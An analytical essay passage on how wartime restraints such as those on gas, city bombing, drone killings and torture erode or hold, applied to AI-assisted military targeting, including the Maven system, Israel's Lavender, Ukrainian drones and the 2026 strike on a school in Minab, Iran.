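American bombers mostly aimed at factories and military installations until 1944, according to *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* (2025). On the night of 9 March 1945, 334 bombers dropped 1,667 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The historian Richard Overy puts the death toll at 80,000 in *The Firebombing of Tokyo* (2025), while Smithsonian Magazine puts it at more than 100,000 and the Taipei Times (2025) at more than 105,000. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

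Churchill thought that bombing cities had become acceptable because it had become common. *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) quotes a 1944 memo in which he told his advisers that people had regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden in the previous war, but that "now, everybody does it as a matter of course". He compared the change to skirts going in and out of fashion. The memo is unusually direct evidence for the theory that use creates acceptance. But some officials had accepted city bombing before their own forces did any. In November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, the American army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told reporters off the record that his bombers would set Japan's "paper cities" on fire, and that "there won't be any hesitation about bombing civilians".

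The norm against attacking civilians also partly recovered. A 1977 treaty bans such attacks, and Legro notes that the American-led coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 tried hard to avoid civilian deaths that might appear on television. By then, guided bombs had made restraint easier, because an air force could hit a factory without burning the district around it.

### Military culture or fear of retaliation?

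Legro attributes the different outcomes to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. Officers treat an enemy's accident as a provocation if a forbidden method suits those beliefs, but find reasons to overlook even a deliberate attack if it doesn't.

The German air force existed mainly to support the army, and Germany did not retaliate for the British raids of May 1940. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly. The British air force, by contrast, had advocated bombing to break enemy morale since the First World War. Its long-serving chief, Hugh Trenchard, held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by 20 to 1. When a dozen stray German aircraft hit London, Britain retaliated within a day, although Churchill may well have known that the raid was a mistake. He had asked about bombing Berlin in July and given 1 September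 as a planning date.

A weakness of this comparison is that the two countries were in very different positions. In May Germany was overrunning France and had little to gain from a second campaign. In August Britain's army was back from the continent in defeat, and bombers were almost its only means of hitting Germany. Either government might have behaved like the other if their positions had been reversed. Legro responds that German restraint outlasted the fall of France, and that Churchill had doubted the value of terrorising civilians until he became prime minister and the air force lobbied him. He also considers the theory that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from British fighter bases, but finds little direct evidence for it.

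The record on gas supports him better, because nobody used the many pretexts for escalation. Polish troops killed several Germans with mustard gas while defending a bridge in 1939. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to publicise the attack, but General Franz Halder stopped it from doing so. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Legro puts the dead at about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them poisoned. The Allies censored the news. Later, at Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, which drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that this was an accident, and the German believed him.

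Neither the German nor the British army much liked gas. It slowed the fast armoured advances that German generals planned, and British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it. The British air force preferred to fill its bombers with explosives and incendiaries.

The rival explanation is deterrence. Britain and the United States publicly threatened in 1942 to answer gas with gas. In late 1943, after more than 3,400 American casualties in four days at Tarawa, the head of the US Army's chemical service asked to use gas against Japan. According to American Heritage, the army refused mainly because Germany might then use gas against the planned landings in France. In the summer of 1944, Churchill wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas in revenge for Germany's flying bombs. His advisers replied that gas would not be decisive, that bombing worked better, and that Germany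 would probably retaliate. According to *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, the alliance partly constrained American policy, since using gas in the Pacific could have exposed London to German gas attacks.

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that danger. The United States had made about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan about 7,500, so Japan could hardly have retaliated against American troops. Marshall argued for using gas on the last Japanese strongholds, saying it was no less humane than flamethrowers. Yet he apparently never took the proposal to President Truman, and the war ended in August. About 75 percent of Americans had opposed using gas first at the time of Tarawa, but by mid-1945 nearly 40 percent supported it. The stigma was weakening, apparently because American losses were rising, even though American forces had not used gas.

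Deterrence helps to explain who suffered gas attacks. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where the victims could not retaliate in kind. But The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* cites scores of other wars in which a state with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none. Fear of retaliation also did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, though both could strike back. The two explanations work best together: fear of retaliation made gas risky to use, and few officers wanted it enough to argue that it was worth the risk. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) himself accepts that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces, along with shortages of raw materials.

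*Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) finds that military culture was a better predictor than international rules. If the same is true for AI, what armed services believe wins wars would be a better guide to its use than what their governments sign.

### Killing by drone

In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, condemned Israel's killing of suspected Palestinian militants. "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that," he told Israeli television. Sixteen months later a CIA drone killed six people in a car in Yemen, including a senior member of al-Qaeda.

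The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President George W. Bush and 563 under President Obama, most of them by drones. In Donald Trump's first term, American forces carried out about 200 strikes in Somalia, and more than 160 in Yemen in 2017 and 2018 alone. They carried out about 50 in Somalia during Joe Biden's four years in office, and more than 100 there in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. The number of strikes has varied by president, but none of the four ended the practice.

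Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, lists new legal terms such as "targeted killings" and "expanded imminence", and argues that they were meant to fit new practices into existing law. Self-defence traditionally allows a state to act against an imminent attack, but in a 2011 paper American government lawyers wrote that imminence did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may also strike a group in another country whose government will not or cannot stop it. A "signature strike" kills people whose behaviour fits a pattern, even if their identities are unknown.

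Other governments followed the United States in killing people with drones. Britain killed one of its own citizens, Reyaad Khan, with a drone in Syria in 2015. Pakistan, which had protested against American strikes, used its own armed drone the same year, and Turkey has used drones to kill many Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria.

Some scholars conclude that the norm against assassination eroded. Andris Banka and Adam Quinn argued in *Killing Norms Softly* (2018) that officials got the public used to a programme by leaking details of it before they formally admitted to it. In *Friction, Not Erosion* (2017), Mathias Großklaus instead saw a clash between an older idea, that states should not kill each other's leaders and officials, and a newer one, that individuals are responsible for their crimes. On that view, presidents exploited a long-standing dispute more than they broke an agreed rule.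 Kgomosotho likewise finds that states are still deeply divided over the new terms after more than two decades, and many have rejected them.

Both views can be right, because they apply to different audiences. Inside the United States, targeted killing shows all four signs of normalisation. It is routine, it has its own rules and budgets, and opponents have had to argue for ending it. It also continued after a publicly exposed failure in August 2021, when a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake but punished nobody. Internationally, a government that kills across a border still has to offer a legal argument, and other governments still reject it.

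Targeted killing has also spread to new targets. In September 2025 American forces began killing people in boats that Trump said were carrying drugs, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100. Many lawyers called these killings unlawful. Trump justified them by calling drug traffickers terrorists, which relied on the earlier acceptance of killing terrorists. The theory of practice predicts this kind of borrowing from precedent.

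### The nuclear taboo

In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". No government has used one in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain this, since the United States also did not use them against enemies that had none. She studied American decisions in the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars and found officials who thought using such a weapon would be wrong or would make their country an outcast. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a taboo and wanted to remove it.

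Vietnam is a good test of the nuclear taboo because the war was long and the United States lost it without using nuclear weapons. But the taboo was not the only reason for restraint. The Soviet Union or China might have retaliated on North Vietnam's behalf, and a 1967 study by scientists advising the Pentagon found that nuclear weapons would have been of little military use in the jungle.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans share the taboo. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), they described an imaginary war that began with an Iranian attack on an American ship. Respondents could choose a ground invasion that would cost another 20,000 American soldiers their lives, or a strike on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Different groups read about different strikes:

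| Strike on Mashhad | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |

About 59 percent said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. The gap between 56 and 67 percent suggests that a small share of people object to nuclear weapons as such. In an earlier experiment with Daryl Press, the researchers asked about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. Only about 19 percent preferred a nuclear weapon when a conventional one would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear one was twice as likely to succeed.

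These answers do not refute Tannenwald, because her evidence concerns leaders, who, unlike survey respondents, have to face allies and live with the other consequences. But the experiments suggest that a president who wanted to break the taboo could find public support in a costly war, as Marshall hoped to find for using gas. Restraint probably depends more on officials and officers than on voters.

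### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Several countries had been developing them, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale that year. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, partly by describing what sudden, incurable blindness would do to a soldier. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the same time. No army is known to have used lasers to blind soldiers on a large scale since then.

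The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for anyone who hopes to stop a weapon before it spreads, but armies gave up fairly little by accepting it. Rifles and artillery already did most of what a blinding laser could do. Armies could also keep the lasers they valued most, such as rangefinders and target markers, and even devices that dazzle people temporarily.

Landmines were harder to give up because armies had used them for decades, but members of the 1997 treaty banning them destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said they needed mines to deter an invasion. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although a country at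 war cannot leave until the war ends.

The departures show that a ban can last a quarter of a century and still fail where people feel most threatened. Unlike what happened with the submarine rules, the five governments gave notice, gave their reasons and left through the treaty's own procedure, and most members stayed.

### Torture after 2001

The convention against torture allows no exceptions. But in August 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that an interrogator committed torture only if he caused pain equal to that of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. The CIA then used methods including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. A Senate committee later found that the agency had held at least 119 people and used its harsher methods on at least 39.

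In a 2009 article on the "slow death" of the norm against torture, Ryder McKeown argued that the life cycle of a norm can run backwards, a process he called "norm regress." In his account, officials who want to revise a norm challenge it from inside the government, others start to treat it as open to debate, and eventually people stop taking it for granted.

The United States partly reversed course on torture. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq caused a scandal in 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew its legal advice on torture that year. Obama closed the CIA's interrogation programme on his second full day in office, and in 2015 Congress limited all agencies to the interrogation methods in an army manual. Trump had promised as a candidate to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse", but did not do so in his first term.

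Courts convicted some of the soldiers from Abu Ghraib but none of the officials who had authorised the CIA's methods. In 2018 the Senate confirmed a woman who had run one of the CIA's secret prisons as the agency's director. The practice failed the fourth test of normalisation because it did not survive exposure. But the 2016 poll on torture suggests that McKeown was right about public opinion. A future president would need to change or ignore a law, but would not have to overcome public horror.

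Some critics argue that the end of CIA detention made killing suspects with drones more attractive, because the government would not have to detain or try them. The timing is consistent with this, but drones were also improving quickly in those years. If the critics are right, restricting one method of coercion increased the use of another.

### What separates the practices that spread from those that did not

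Four conditions might distinguish these cases: how useful the armed forces thought the practice was, how easily outsiders could detect its use, whether users feared retaliation in kind, and how strong the stigma was beforehand.

| Practice | Usefulness to its users | Use easy to recognise | Fear of retaliation in kind | Earlier stigma | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | Fairly | Low for Germany | Strong | Limit collapsed |
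| Bombing of cities | High, in Britain's view | Yes, but not the intention | High | Strong | Collapsed, later partly recovered |
| Gas between the main powers | Moderate | Yes | High until 1945 | Strong | Held |
| Nuclear weapons | Disputed | Yes | High against nuclear states | Grew after 1945 | Held |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Fairly | Moderate | Strong | Held |
| Landmines | Moderate | Fairly | Low | Grew in the 1990s | Held for most members |
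| Drone killings | High | Often | Low | Moderate | Spread |
| Torture by the CIA | Disputed | No | Low | Strong | Returned, then partly reversed |

Eight cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Even if each condition were only a yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations. The cases could cover at most half of them, so several explanations would fit. Anyone rating the cases also knows the outcomes already, and may judge a weapon less useful because armies gave it up.

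Stigma was strong in most of the cases that collapsed as well as in those that held, so it is not enough on its own. The limits that held best applied to weapons or methods that were only modestly useful, and they drew a line that was easy to see. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that two enemies can agree on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule against bombing civilians was more like "some gas", because cities contain factories and bombs miss their targets.

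Armed forces expect AI to be very useful, so in this respect it resembles bombing and drones more than gas. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy is based on the belief that speed wins wars, which AI suits. If Legro is right, officers who share that belief will see an enemy's use of AI as a reason to go further and will blame their own failures on bad luck. There may be exceptions, such as pilots who don't want to be replaced.

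AI is also harder to recognise than any weapon in the table. Gas leaves burns and a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a bomb makes the same crater whether an analyst or a program chose the target. A drone that attacks on its own may look identical to one controlled by a pilot. Cameras that recognise faces are easier to spot, though a passer-by cannot tell what the police do with the images.

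Fear of retaliation does little to deter governments from using AI for coercion. An army whose enemy uses AI to find targets will want the same software, and neither side has much reason to fear AI targeting more than ordinary bombing. People under surveillance by their own government can't monitor it in the same way. A government may worry that its successors will use the system against it, but only if it expects to lose power.

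Many people find the idea of a machine that decides to kill repugnant, but software that ranks suspects or merges databases carries much less stigma, partly because it looks like office work. Campaigners call for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Kgomosotho traces that phrase from a niche idea in civil society to a central term in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, though some states reject it.

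By these conditions, most coercive uses of AI are closer to drone killings than to poison gas. The most likely exceptions are narrow uses that already frighten governments, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. The rule was simple to state and neither country had an obvious military reason to break it, but neither can inspect the other's launch systems to check compliance.

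## Has AI-assisted targeting become ordinary in war?

Armies have rapidly increased their use of software that helps choose targets. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, in which software searched drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts. In 2026 American commanders used its successor in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. By then, Israel had used AI to find targets in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine had used it against each other. But frequent use is one of four signs of normalisation. The other three depend on how armies and their critics responded when things went wrong, especially after an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

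### From sensor data to a strike

Palantir builds the current American system, the Maven Smart System. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it works, largely from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. With details from other press accounts, the process looks roughly like this:

1. Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and shows them together. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems.
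2. Image-recognition software picks out objects such as vehicles. Fixed sites mostly come from a military database that analysts have built up over decades.
3. Planners ask for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries. Maven ranks the entries by importance, distance or the chance of destroying them.
4. Maven suggests which unit should attack each target, from which direction and with which weapon.
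5. Staff review the targets, and a commander approves the strikes.
6. After an attack, Maven goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

People make choices throughout, but officials usually mean the fifth step when they say that a human decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). Military lawyers examine the standing list of targets, and reviewers normally recheck each planned target in the last day or two before a strike (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). But a reviewer who relies on the same database as the software will not notice that the database is wrong. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence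 to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites an official who said that once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, it can go unreviewed until someone considers striking it.

Accounts differ on how much the language model in Maven contributes. Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024, though other companies' models have since replaced it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Both may be right, because a program can suggest targets without creating them if it sorts and ranks entries analysts made years ago.

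Maven was poor at recognising objects two years before the war. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, it identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since. These figures also concern objects in images, so they are weak evidence about a list of buildings whose locations are already known.

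### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, Israel's military has used one system, the Gospel, to suggest buildings to attack and another, Lavender, to suggest people. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the air force had previously run out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. The Gospel kept supplying targets for much longer, according to *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), an analysis by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm.

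What the public knows about Lavender comes mainly from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.
- The army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 10 percent were wrong.
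- Early in the war, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. For some senior commanders they accepted more than 100.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working 40 hours a week could get through the list in about five weeks. Sania and colleagues compare six systems, including Lavender, and identify this kind of weakness as a general feature of such systems: users don't comply with rules that require human oversight.

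The Israeli military denied most of this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and commanders weighed the expected civilian harm of each strike. In a statement that Chatham House quotes, it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

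Later reporting supports the claim about civilian deaths better than the claims about software. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on ordinary fighters. The Israeli military acknowledged it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said it still followed the law. These rules would have permitted many civilian deaths even if analysts had drawn up every target list by hand.

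Nobody outside the Israeli military can check the 10 percent figure. It depends on who counted as a militant, and one of Abraham's sources said that the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. Outsiders also don't know how many of the people Lavender marked died in strikes, or how many of those strikes would have happened without it. Airwars has documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month of the war. That is strong evidence about the bombing, but it doesn't show which of them died in strikes on people Lavender had marked.

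### More lawful targets, more lawful deaths

Sullivan points out that the law sets no limit on total civilian deaths. One reply is that better information should make each strike less deadly, but total deaths could still rise if the number of strikes increases enough.

Suppose an army can find 200 lawful targets in a month and expects each strike to kill four civilians. With AI, it finds 2,000, and better information cuts the expected civilian deaths per strike to one.

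| | Strikes | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| With AI | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| With AI, break-even | 2,000 | 0.4 | 800 |

Each strike now kills 75 percent fewer people and is easier to justify legally, but total deaths are two and a half times as high. Because the number of strikes rose tenfold, deaths per strike would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the total at 800.

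Sullivan cites a 730-fold increase in targets in Gaza, from 50 a year to 100 a day, but this overstates the growth in bombing. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in an earlier conflict in Gaza the military attacked only about half of the targets the new system produced. The figure of 50 a year was also for times without a major war. Shortages of aircraft and bombs can also limit how many targets an army attacks.

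The law of war should also slow the growth in deaths. An army that has already hit the most important targets moves on to minor ones, and the law allows fewer civilian deaths when the military advantage is smaller. If +972's sources are right, Israel weakened that limit by adopting rules that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter.

### What Ukraine's drones do alone

Weapons used in Ukraine mostly have limited autonomy. Modules like the one TAF Drones sells guide a drone only through the last stage of its attack, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good, and the software follows that pattern of pixels and steers the drone into the vehicle. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share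 of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

The pilot can no longer call off the attack if, for example, a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle, although jamming would have prevented that anyway. Drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable keep the pilot connected, because jamming does not affect the cable. Both sides have used these drones in large numbers, so jamming does not always lead an army to adopt autonomy.

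Letting the drone find its own targets is harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Ukrainian companies interviewed by the newspaper preferred to leave the final decision to a person because the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too great. Sullivan criticises combat testing for shifting risk onto soldiers and civilians, but in this case it has made developers more cautious about full autonomy.

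Ukraine also uses AI for much of its battlefield surveillance. A deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, found targets and put them on a map, according to Chatham House. Project Maven set out to do something similar in 2017.

### The bombing of Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, and one strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The White House says American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

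Airwars compared the opening days with earlier campaigns, using the numbers of targets that the militaries themselves had announced:

| Campaign | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, first four days, 2026 | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | about 480 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of escalation, 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600, then 280 later that week |
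| Israel in Iran, 12 days, 2025 | 900 | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | more than 1,000 | about 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | just over 3,000 | about 17 |

The first row adds two air forces together. The United States alone announced just over 2,000 targets in four days, or about 500 a day. That is close to Israel's rate in Gaza and roughly 25 times the American rate in Yemen a year before. AI does not explain all of that difference. The Houthis in Yemen offered fewer targets than Iran, a country of 90 million people with a large army, and the United States had spent decades compiling its list for Iran. Airwars thinks AI probably fed into the target lists, but says exactly how remains unclear.

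The pace did not produce a victory. According to reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Similar complaints followed the bombing of North Korea and Vietnam, long before this software existed.

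### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The counts of the dead differ:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 168 children and 14 adults |
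| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported it | 168 people, most of them children |
| Iranian health officials and state media in early March | at least 175 |

The prosecutor's figure comes from Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, and the UN mission's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Four months after the attack, there was no complete list of the dead, according to the Associated Press investigation in 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

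The best-supported explanation for the US strike on the Iranian girls' school is that planners used old intelligence. The school had once shared a compound with a neighbouring base. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, and images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the yard, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. The Decoder reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

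The databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior Pentagon officers were pressing their juniors for targets, so analysts updated the most dangerous ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many less urgent entries, including the one for Minab, unchanged. Two sources told CNN's Cohen that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

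The military could have checked the first day's fixed targets before the war, so a shortage of time is only a partial excuse. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each site with recent images, 125 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. That is a small team for a military that employs thousands of people to compile such lists.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that no missile had gone astray, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That fits the account of stale intelligence, in which planners aimed at the building believing it was military. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Cooper had testified in May that the strike "correlated" with an American attack.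 President Trump said in June that he didn't think American forces were responsible, and later that a mistake or old intelligence was possible. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

AI's role in the strike has not been established. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that human analysts were to blame for missing the changes in the images and publicly available information about the school. Officials told the New York Times the same month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But in October, EconoTimes relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that some of Cooper's staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

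These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a human error in the database could have led Maven to recommend the school, and staff could then have accepted the recommendation without checking it. Nobody has shown that the school would have escaped the strike if planners had drawn up the target list without Maven. A list they compiled themselves from the same database would have contained the same entry.

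### How readily people accept a machine's advice

The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is an allegation of automation bias. Experiments show that this bias exists, but most of them test students or members of the public, who lack military training and don't work under a chain of command.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked 558 people to play a drone operator. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Its advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. Even so, about two thirds changed their minds when it disagreed. Their judgements were right about 70 percent of the time before the advice and about 50 percent afterwards, which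 is no better than chance.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people choose which friendly unit should attack which target. Reliable software helped them choose faster. When the software was usually but not always right, its errors did more harm if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. Maven does both, combining data on one screen and recommending a plan of attack.

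In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on the simpler task of identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, basic training in AI could temporarily make them more likely to over-rely on it, though their officers may also drill them to question what they see.

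The best evidence about real crews still comes from the Patriot incidents of 2003, which involved operators whom the army had trained to trust the system. A more direct test would be to slip false targets into the lists that serving officers review during exercises, and record how many they approve at different speeds. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans they check. Armies may have run such tests in secret. Published results would be stronger evidence than further assurances that a human decides.

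### The case for these systems

People without AI also bomb the wrong buildings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab, since software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and an ordinary internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World summarises in *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official database itself.

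Supporters also compare AI targeting to self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but may have fewer than human drivers do. The comparison is fair in principle, but it requires a rate, which researchers can calculate for cars by dividing accidents by miles driven. To calculate one for Maven, they would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes and how many civilians died at each, and the Pentagon has published neither figure. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that officials consider the targeting in Iran, including Minab, better than what was possible without Maven. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

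The military has weakened its own ability to find out what happened at Minab. After a significant strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered such a review for Minab by early July, and that Cooper's command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned, even though the command was still bombing Iran. An American official replied that the separate investigation had replaced the usual review. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

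Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing methods will make such errors faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He also says that militaries rarely ask companies for features that would prevent civilian harm. The changes to Maven suggest that companies can supply such features quickly when asked.

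### Maven as a permanent programme

AI-assisted targeting is now routine in at least the US, Israeli, Ukrainian and Russian armed forces. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Chatham House concludes that AI-assisted targeting "is becoming the norm in warfare".

Maven also now has its own continuing funding in the American budget. According to Developments Today, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg went ahead with making it a programme of record after Minab, so it no longer depends on money for experiments. He required every branch of the military to adopt it by September 2026. Critics said this would spread the system before anyone had fixed the problems with outdated data.

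Maven stayed in use after Minab, but it is less certain that Minab was an exposed failure of AI, because the Pentagon has disclosed so little and the main fault may have been in the database. The military gave Maven more work checking intelligence and strengthened the procedures by which people review targets before a strike. It treated the failure as a fault to repair, whereas NASA's engineers had redefined the damage they found as acceptable. But nothing suggests that the military considered using less AI.

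Officials seldom have to defend using AI to find targets, and in that narrow sense the practice has become ordinary, but they still have to defend how much control humans keep. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Secretary Hegseth asking how much the military had used AI in the strikes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Officials still answer such questions by insisting that people make the decisions, which suggests that the issue still matters to people.

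Weapons that choose their own targets are at an earlier stage, though the Pentagon is building an institution around drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star officer. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Many of the drones will have human pilots, so the command does not commit the United States to weapons that attack on their own. It would, however, create career paths, budgets and a senior officer with an interest in more autonomy. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

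## Does AI surveillance strengthen a government's hold on its people?

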